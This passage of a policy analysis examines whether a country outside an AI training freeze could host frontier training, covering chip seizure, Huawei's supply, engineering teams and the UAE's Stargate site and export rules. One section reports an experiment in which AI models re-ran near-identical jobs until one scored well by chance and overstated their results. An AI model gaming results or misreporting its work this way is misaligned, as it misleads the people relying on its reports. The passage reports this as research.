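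An agreement would give a host more reason to seize a foreign operator's chips. An American operator would have to stop any forbidden training at its sites abroad, which might leave the chips there idle. The host would also have less to lose if the parties had already stopped selling to it. Seizure would be much riskier for a government that still hoped to buy more chips, because other suppliers would be unlikely to keep shipping to it afterward.

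No one has yet seized a frontier-scale AI data centre, so what a host would gain has to be inferred from what such a site contains. The host would get chips, servers, network and cooling in working order, already connected to power. At Colossus 2's costs, equipment providing 250,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $8 billion. The host would also save the two to three years that most countries need to bring a new site into operation, and it might find training data, proprietary software or the weights of a finished model.

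A foreign operator could make much of that unusable. It can manage a site remotely, and with a little warning it could lock its accounts, erase its software and destroy the keys to encrypted data. The host would then have to reinstall everything. This should be feasible with Nvidia's chips, because the programming tools for them are widely available and many engineers know them. It would probably be much harder with the chips that Google and Amazon designed for their own data centres, because fewer outsiders have experience with them.

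The host would also lose the manufacturer's repairs and replacement parts, and most of the foreign staff would presumably leave. Local technicians might know the building well but still be unable to keep 100,000 chips working together on one training run.

American officials would have little power over the seized chips themselves. The passage of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes requires a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, which would add little after an open seizure because everyone would already know where the chips were. The passage does not require a way to switch chips off. A remote off-switch would give officials more power if the host could not remove it.

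The parties could still attack the site, and its former operator could give them its exact layout. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted the power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can be enough to take a large cluster offline. The parties would have time to act, because the host would first have to get the site working again and would then need nearly four months for a run like GPT-6 Astra's.

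### Huawei as the other supplier

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the obvious alternative to Nvidia. If China were a party to the agreement, it would have to stop Huawei from supplying hosts outside it too, so Huawei could supply them only before the agreement began or after China left.

Huawei has few chips to spare. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, which will equal 23 million H100s. The 250,000 H100-equivalents in the example would take 28% of Huawei's production that year.

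Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can supply. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that the company had postponed its expansion abroad. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, according to TechNode (2026). These would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Outlook Business relays a report that Huawei might need more than a year to deliver them and hopes to send only small quantities overseas.

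Huawei also depends on some of the same foreign suppliers as Nvidia. One of its main chips, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory.

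If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it might reach 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI compares the two companies to judge the race between the United States and China, where 1% is very little, but that output would matter more to a haven under a freeze. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for three clusters that could each repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in 100 days. If China left the agreement and sold even a quarter of Huawei's output to one country, that country could have a frontier-scale cluster within a year.

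The best public account of a large site running on Huawei's chips is a study of the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units and estimate how much power the computers could use. Epoch AI used blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers to tell which buildings were operating, and sales figures to infer which chips were likely inside.

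Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at 7% of Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 has since grown, so the share is now about 5.5%. At 40% utilisation, Horinger could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about six months, or of GPT-6 Astra in about a year.

A host that built with Huawei's chips would need much more money and power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW of IT power and $6.4 billion of capital for the site, or 2.1 kilowatts and $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Both are about two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2. At these rates, a host that wanted 250,000 H100-equivalents would need about 525 MW and $20 billion, which a rich Gulf state could provide more easily than most. The first building at Horinger took twenty months from land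 clearing to operation.

Huawei's chips can support larger sites than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia that probably uses them. The site already has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Its owner has said the campus handles work related to training.

It is less certain whether Huawei's chips are good enough for a frontier training run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, but Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software and tools "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on them by 2028 or even 2027. In September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools that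 work on Huawei's chips.

DeepSeek intends to use its 160,000 new chips to run finished models and has no current plans to train on them, which is a reason for caution. Shan and Patel attribute much of the recent progress to DeepSeek's engineers, because Huawei has no frontier laboratory of its own to test its chips. A foreign host that bought the same hardware would need engineers of similar ability and would have to find them outside the two countries where most of them work.

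## The engineers a training run needs

Most people who have trained a frontier model work in the United States or China. A state hosting training outside the agreement would have to hire some of them, train its own engineers, or use AI systems instead.

A frontier training run needs four groups of specialists. Infrastructure engineers keep tens of thousands of chips running as a single machine. Data teams collect, filter and mix the text from which the model learns. Researchers choose the model's design and size, the order of the data and the settings that determine how much each training step adjusts the weights. Post-training teams then adapt the model to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks. Epoch AI divides the research work of a frontier company into over sixty tasks in six categories, and describes its list as a first attempt.

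### Keeping the chips running together

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips work in step, each waiting for the slowest before continuing. If one chip fails, the whole run stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions to a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in high-bandwidth memory caused 155 of them and software bugs only 48. Meta's software handled most hardware faults without human help, and the job spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

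Numerical errors were much harder to deal with. A chip can return a wrong result without reporting a fault, and the error then spreads through the model. Engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and some of the searches took days. In one case, the values of 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped by more than ten million.

Restarting the whole cluster after each failure becomes impractical at larger scale. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. At that rate, a 116-day run like GPT-6 Astra's would have over 9,000 failures. Meta divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The others keep training, and the stopped group rejoins them when it can.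 This raises productive time to 80%, so the same training would take 1.8 times as long without it. The design is public, but Meta built it on its own version of Nvidia's communication software, so a haven's engineers would have to write and debug an equivalent.

A haven aiming for a smaller run could avoid much of this. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs only about 12,000 Blackwell chips, and conventional restarts work well at that size. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 GPUs productive 97% of the time for three months despite 38,236 detected failures, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

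Even a cluster of a few hundred chips can be hard for a new team to run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, on which the start-up Upstage trained a model called Solar Open in late 2025. Training speed per GPU fell by more than a fifth when the engineers went from 16 servers to 60, and they had to retune the software to recover it. A data-loading fault made one training run take over eight hours to start. A storage bottleneck appeared only at around 60 servers, after tests on two to four had shown nothing wrong, and five companies had to combine their monitoring data to find the cause. The five included Lablup, which makes software for managing such clusters, and Nvidia's Korean branch.

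A team that practises on a small cluster may not encounter the problems of a large one. Few people have experience with 100,000 chips, because few companies have ever run that many together.

### What outsiders can learn

Much of the rest of the work is public, though the public part gets thinner toward the frontier:

| Work | What anyone can obtain | What few people hold |
|---|---|---|
| Running the cluster | Nvidia's tools; Meta's and ByteDance's papers on failures | Experience with the largest clusters; companies' own software |
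| Preparing data | Web text; open datasets | Examples written by paid experts; the best filtering methods |
| Choosing the recipe | Reports on open models | Settings for the largest runs; results of failed experiments |
| Post-training | Published techniques | Collections of practice tasks; how much computation to spend on each |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford and other institutions, points out that most training data is already on the internet. Having experts label and correct data is the expensive part, and companies usually keep the results private. A rich government could pay for new labelling, so data seems a smaller obstacle than the training recipe.

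METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some direct evidence that companies hold back valuable knowledge about recipes. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR see internal measurements of pretraining and post-training, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have commercial reasons to be cautious, so the redactions don't show how much a competitor would gain. But an engineer who left Anthropic would remember at least some of what METR could not print, including which ideas had failed, and could save a haven from testing them again.

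### How many people it takes

Technical reports usually name everyone who contributed, which gives a rough idea of team sizes. South Korea's recent models come from small groups. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors to a model that the phone company SK Telecom released in August. Twenty worked on data, 18 on the model, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 39 core contributors and 13 others for Upstage's next model.

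DeepSeek, which is much closer to the frontier, has a larger team. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) lists 89 researchers and engineers with first names from A to L alone, so the whole group probably exceeded 150. The team has also grown quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) lists 83 people with first names from A to H, up from 49 in the June paper.

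Google's lists are longer still. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists people alphabetically by surname and names 88 before it is halfway through H. Gemma is Google's family of smaller, freely available models, so the team behind Google's leading model, Gemini, is presumably larger.

These lists are only a loose guide. Some contributors may have worked on a model for only a few weeks, and others who mattered aren't listed. The two infrastructure engineers on SK Telecom's list could hardly have built and maintained a cluster alone. Upstage's thirteen additional contributors included academics at Stanford and New York University, whom the MIRI draft would bar from helping a haven.

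A team of around 50 can evidently produce a competent model with help from suppliers. A haven that wanted to approach the frontier would probably need a team closer to DeepSeek's 150 or more. It would also need to replace people who left. Eight of the 89 people on DeepSeek's June list had left by the time the report appeared, and at least two more had by September. DeepSeek can recruit from a large domestic industry, but in a country with only one laboratory, losing a few key people could delay a run by months.

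### Where the engineers come from

Some countries train most of their own AI workers, and others import nearly all of them. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a workforce report's estimates of how much of each country's AI talent studied there:

| Country | Share of AI talent educated in the country |
|---|---|
| Israel | Over 90% |
| United States | Nearly 70% |
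| Singapore | Over 50% |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 50% |
| United Arab Emirates | About 15% |

The figures cover AI workers in general, and only a tiny fraction of them could run a frontier training job. The figures also don't measure how many workers each country has, so Saudi Arabia could have far fewer experts than Singapore even though their shares match. They do show how exposed a country is to foreigners leaving. Israel's workforce would be fairly secure on this measure, while the Emirates could lose most of theirs.

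In the Oxford memo, Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about countries other than the United States and China. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from one of these countries or now work in one. They think a group of middle-sized countries could "call home" many of these researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and a project they believed in.

This count is weak evidence of who would move to a haven. It includes anyone born outside the two countries, so a Canadian who has spent twenty years at Google in California is one of the 87. Citations also reflect influential ideas, often from many years ago, more than recent experience of keeping a huge cluster running. The memo's scenario is a partnership of several democracies, some of which would probably join an agreement and then couldn't lawfully offer their returning researchers a frontier run.

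### Hiring a core team

The Gulf states have tested how far money can make up for a small domestic workforce. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the Emirates offer specialists ten-year residence visas. The university and its partners have developed a line of open models called K2. An early K2 model used 480 GPUs, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week, which the team handled by keeping four spare servers ready. By November 2026, the data work alone had 35 named contributors, according to *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), and seven of them had worked on the data for all three stages, from pretraining to post-training.

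A Gulf institution can therefore assemble a capable group within a few years. But MBZUAI also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2025, because many of the people it wanted already lived there. If the United States joined an agreement that banned frontier-scale training, it could close such a laboratory or limit what its staff did. The researchers would then have to move abroad or give up their jobs.

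Money and chips may not be enough to reach the frontier, even for a major AI company. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Meta appeared to have struggled to get there partly because it lacked enough leading researchers, despite having abundant computing power and data. According to Just Security, G42, the Emirates' state-backed AI company, has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies, although it can now buy almost any chip it wants.

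Just Security expects the conflict with Iran to make it harder for the Gulf states to attract and keep top researchers. Many technology workers in Israel have asked to relocate in recent years, but an industry group there says local talent has offset the problem. The Emirates have much less local talent to draw on.

Sanctions would also deter engineers from moving to Russia, Iran or North Korea, because those who went might be unable to transfer savings, travel freely or return to a job at a Western company. Emigrants from these countries are probably the most realistic recruits, but those who built careers abroad would have the most to lose by going back. The governments might instead keep their existing experts from leaving, but this would not bring in anyone with frontier experience.

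The risk of arrest under the MIRI draft would deter recruits from moving even to a rich and pleasant host, since the risk would last as long as the agreement did. People with strong family ties in member states would be especially reluctant. People who were originally from the haven, or who thought the agreement was wrong, might accept the risk.

Still, a freeze would also help a haven recruit, because many American and Chinese engineers would have little work left in the field they knew best. The haven would need to persuade perhaps one or two hundred of them, and some would care more about the work than the pay. Under Belfield's arrangement, engineers could continue their work at home, so only a very generous or unusually permissive host would attract them.

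Recruiting engineers is also much easier before an agreement takes effect, when moving to Abu Dhabi is an ordinary career decision. A government that planned to stay outside the agreement would have as much reason to hire early as to stockpile chips.

### Whether AI can replace the missing engineers

AI already does a large part of the programming at the leading laboratories, and its abilities on well-defined tasks are improving very quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold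 increase per year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for more error in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The exact horizons were less certain, and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Keeping a cluster running involves many tasks whose results an engineer can check fairly easily, such as making a training script run faster or getting a failed server to rejoin the job. AI could probably let a small infrastructure team do the work of a much larger one.

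Choosing a recipe takes more judgment, and AI models have done less well at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better post-training technique. Epoch compared their work with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly copied older techniques and achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports.

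A haven doesn't need to invent much, though, since it could succeed by copying what others had done. The experiment's more relevant results come from newer models whose training data apparently described the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. Even with a published method to follow, AI working alone couldn't fully reproduce the result. But this was one technique and a small number of attempts, and a competent person supervising the model might have fixed the problem quickly.

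The same weakness appears in other tests of open-ended work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. METR had models design evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

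*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside a real company. At an 80% success rate, forecasts built on METR's trend imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models handle in its own research, and 41 times as long as those at Google. These comparisons leave out Anthropic, where METR found the strongest evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the change.

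These findings are easier to reconcile if AI mainly multiplies the work of people who are already skilled. Anthropic's researchers can choose promising experiments and recognise a bad result, and AI then does more of the work for them. A haven without such people would gain less from AI and would struggle to notice when an AI system had exaggerated its success. AI seems likely to reduce the number of engineers a haven needs, perhaps by a lot, well before it removes the need for a core of experienced ones. But the length of tasks AI can complete is growing tenfold a year, so that judgment might not hold for long.

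A haven may also be unable to use the best models, because the leading American companies run them on their own servers and could cut off customers in a non-party. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, considers a complete cut-off extreme in ordinary times because it would ruin the exporter's reputation, but parties enforcing an agreement would have a strong reason to impose one. A haven could still use open models it had already downloaded. Leicht puts those about a generation behind the frontier, and running them on its own chips would leave the haven fewer for training.

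METR has measured how much an older model can slow a team down. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered a single task and compared two closed models, so the gap between an open model and the best closed one could be different.

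That gap would grow under an agreement that let the parties keep training. On METR's trend, a model six months out of date can handle tasks about a third as long as the newest model can. Under a freeze, the parties' models would stop improving too, so a haven with good open models would be no further behind after two years than at the start.

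## The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the launch of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was planned to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), making it the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI.

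The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could hold enough chips to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in under four months. The country also has money, electricity and a government that can build fast. But the chips are American, American companies are due to run them, and the US government decides who may buy more.

### Money and electricity

Abu Dhabi can easily afford a frontier cluster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the capital cost at $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi wealth fund that owns part of G42, has $385 billion, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

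The state also backs MGX, an AI investment company that puts much of its money abroad, most recently into a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral. Funds from the region are also reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Such investments would give a haven little computing power if the countries receiving them had joined the agreement.

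Electricity would limit the full campus but not a single training cluster. At 5 GW, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Five gigawatts is roughly the output of Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, whose four reactors have a capacity of 5.6 GW. Gas plants generate most of the country's remaining electricity. The first 200 MW of the campus would add about 1% to demand, so the government could power one frontier cluster without building a new plant.

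### What is running now

G42 began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's computing capacity as zero, but expected 200 MW of IT power and 253,000 H100-equivalents by 1 December. The estimate was partly a guess because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI therefore compared the site with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was running more than a year late.

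Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has since finished both buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use. Khazna is also about to deliver the 100 MW Ajman site, according to Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*. Stargate UAE therefore had finished buildings in early December 2026 but was probably not yet training anything.

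If the chips arrive as Epoch AI expects, these are the times for a final run at 40% utilisation:

| Final run | FLOP | First 200 MW | Full 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 11 days | 1.4 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 57 days | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 114 days | 14 days |
| The frontier a year later, after fivefold growth | 5 × 10²⁷ | 572 days | 72 days |

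A developer who had to work out the training method from scratch would need to run experiments, which would more than double these times. Even so, the first two buildings could produce a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra within about eight months. That would be enough to reach the frontier under a freeze, but for only a year or so if the parties kept training.

Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which now looks early. Epoch assumed that work on eight more buildings would start around December 2025, perhaps staggered over several months, but Khazna is only now mobilising for the next phase. The first two buildings took about eighteen months from land clearing to completion, so if work on the next eight started in early 2027, they would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

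### From slow licences to the July rule

The UAE has wanted large numbers of American chips for years, but for most of that time it got few. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, the UAE was in the middle tier, with a cap on the number of chips it could receive. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before the campus launch, but older rules still required a licence for every sale.

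The United States and the UAE had agreed on a framework that reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 had sought 100,000 of them. The licences came slowly, partly because American officials worried about G42's ties to China, and partly because the Commerce Department wanted the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States. G42 was left out of the first export deal, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

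In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the total is about 88,000 H100-equivalents. Just Security describes the chips as enough for a 100 MW data centre, which would hold 126,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio of chips to power. By either estimate, the approval covered no more than half of the first 200 MW. The GPT-6 Astra run would take between 230 and 330 days on these chips.

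G42 tried to win American trust by offering US officials a way to monitor how its chips are used. In February 2026, it announced a system for controlling the American chips in its data centres (The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, 2026). A State Department official told Congress that the company would build a "common operating picture" that would let US policymakers check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. In April, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But by July, G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of unknown size.

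The Commerce Department then eased its export controls for the UAE on 10 July 2026. Its notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons, and into group A:5, alongside close US allies. The department cited the country's help in the war with Iran, and said the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

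The move to A:5 did not itself free the sale of AI chips. The notice kept the licence requirement for the UAE and then exempted a list of buyers:

| Buyer | AI chips since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and the maker of Grok | No licence needed |
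| MGX | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence needed |

Just Security describes the result as near-unfettered access for the government and G42, which could now buy millions of chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), stresses that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of AI chips to the country. The two descriptions are compatible because the rule's large benefits go almost entirely to the buyers on the list. The terms for government agencies matter most for a possible haven. Agencies can import AI chips with no cap and no expiry date, though they would need a licence if they bought the chips for a contractor or a state-owned company to use.

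### Which conditions lapsed

The Commerce Department had imposed its security conditions through individual licences, so they no longer applied to buyers who didn't need one. Just Security points out that this also removed the limits on Chinese customers using Emirati data centres remotely, and left the US government with less information and legal authority to protect model weights stored there.

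In November 2026, the department restored much of the control over Chinese customers. A new rule requires a licence for AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Chinese company with that many would need ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

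The July exemptions do not override this control, because under the July notice approved buyers must still obey the part of the regulations that contains it. G42 therefore could not legally rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer without a licence. But the November control concerns Chinese customers, so it does not limit the size of the models an Emirati laboratory may train for itself.

### How Washington could reverse the rule

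G42's exemption will end on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" by then or the department extends it. They could also apply for fresh approval. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies". G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but have made no decision, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW.

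The department could also withdraw the other exemptions. It made the July rule without a public comment period, and a later administration could presumably undo it just as quickly. Political support for the rule is uneven. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the favourable treatment of MGX, which had used a cryptocurrency issued by a Trump family company to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). A company linked to G42's chairman had earlier bought 49% of the Trump family company. US officials deny that these deals were connected to the chip approvals.

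A reversal would stop new deliveries but would not bring back chips already in Abu Dhabi. Until April, G42 can legally import as many chips as its suppliers will sell it. It has finished or nearly finished buildings for 300 MW, enough for about 380,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's ratio, and it could store more chips until it had room for them. If the United States began to negotiate a freeze after those chips had arrived, export licences could no longer keep a frontier-scale cluster out of the country.

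### Who owns, operates and uses the sites

G42 is building Stargate UAE and will probably own the chips, according to Epoch AI. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls the company and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The partners announced in 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster, and OpenAI will be its main user. Some of the capacity is for the UAE itself. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the completed one-gigawatt cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models.

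On the rest of the campus, G42 leads a group of investors and builders that includes American companies. Under the July rule, those on the list could install their own chips there. Amazon runs its data centres elsewhere in the country as part of its cloud business and rents out the computing power.

If the United States joined a freeze and the UAE did not, OpenAI would have to stop any forbidden training in Abu Dhabi. At an Amazon site, the UAE government would have to seize the machines to use them for training. At Stargate UAE, G42 would probably own the machines already and would only have to end OpenAI's tenancy. G42 would still lose the American operators and probably their software.

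The sale of G42 would change that. A company with a majority of American shareholders would probably have to follow US law on forbidden training, and the Emirati government would again have to seize foreign property to use the company's chips. The condition Washington attached to G42's chip supply might therefore do more to prevent a haven than the old reporting requirements did, although it would not affect chips the government had bought directly.

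### What Abu Dhabi has trained

Two institutions have produced most of the country's models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes the Falcon series. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) leads the K2 line. Anyone can download the weights of all the models below.

A common way to estimate the computation in a training run is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. This gives the following figures:

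| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (TII) | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-65B (MBZUAI and partners) | 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| K2-V2 (MBZUAI) | 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The UAE fell further behind the largest AI training runs between 2023 and 2025. Falcon 180B was among the largest open models when TII released it in 2023, but it used roughly a fifth of the computation of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. TII trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, then turned to much smaller models. K2-V2, released in 2025, used slightly more computation than Falcon 180B, but by then the largest known run, Grok 4's, had used about a hundred times as much.

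MBZUAI was more than three years behind OpenAI in the computation it used for training. Its K2-V2 model, released in December 2025, used about a quarter as much as GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. The gap in ability was smaller because MBZUAI had better data and methods to draw on than OpenAI had in 2022. But some of those methods came from abroad. K2 Think, which MBZUAI released in September 2025 to compete on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, started from the weights of Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

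The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could repeat the K2-V2 training run in about fourteen hours. Chips would then no longer limit the laboratories, but they would have to move from clusters of hundreds or a few thousand chips to one of about 100,000, with a local workforce that depends heavily on foreigners. MBZUAI's newest model, K2-Horizon, shows that the university can field a sizeable team, but a team skilled at training models of this size could still lose months to unfamiliar failures.

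It isn't clear that Abu Dhabi wants to train frontier models. In 2025, Gulf officials hoped that American chips would let companies like G42 develop their own. Just Security finds that most of the newer deals apply existing technology instead, such as G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 covered energy, investment and public services.

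### The Iranian attacks

After war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and data centres were among its first targets. In March it damaged two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

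Iran also threatened Stargate UAE in April, when its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Satellite images suggested in July that construction was continuing. But the war has disrupted ports, delayed shipments, raised the cost of materials and made skilled workers harder to attract. Two people who helped build the Carnegie model of data-centre finances co-wrote the Just Security article, which adapts the model to wartime. The adapted model assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of capital cost. On these assumptions, which the article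 calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

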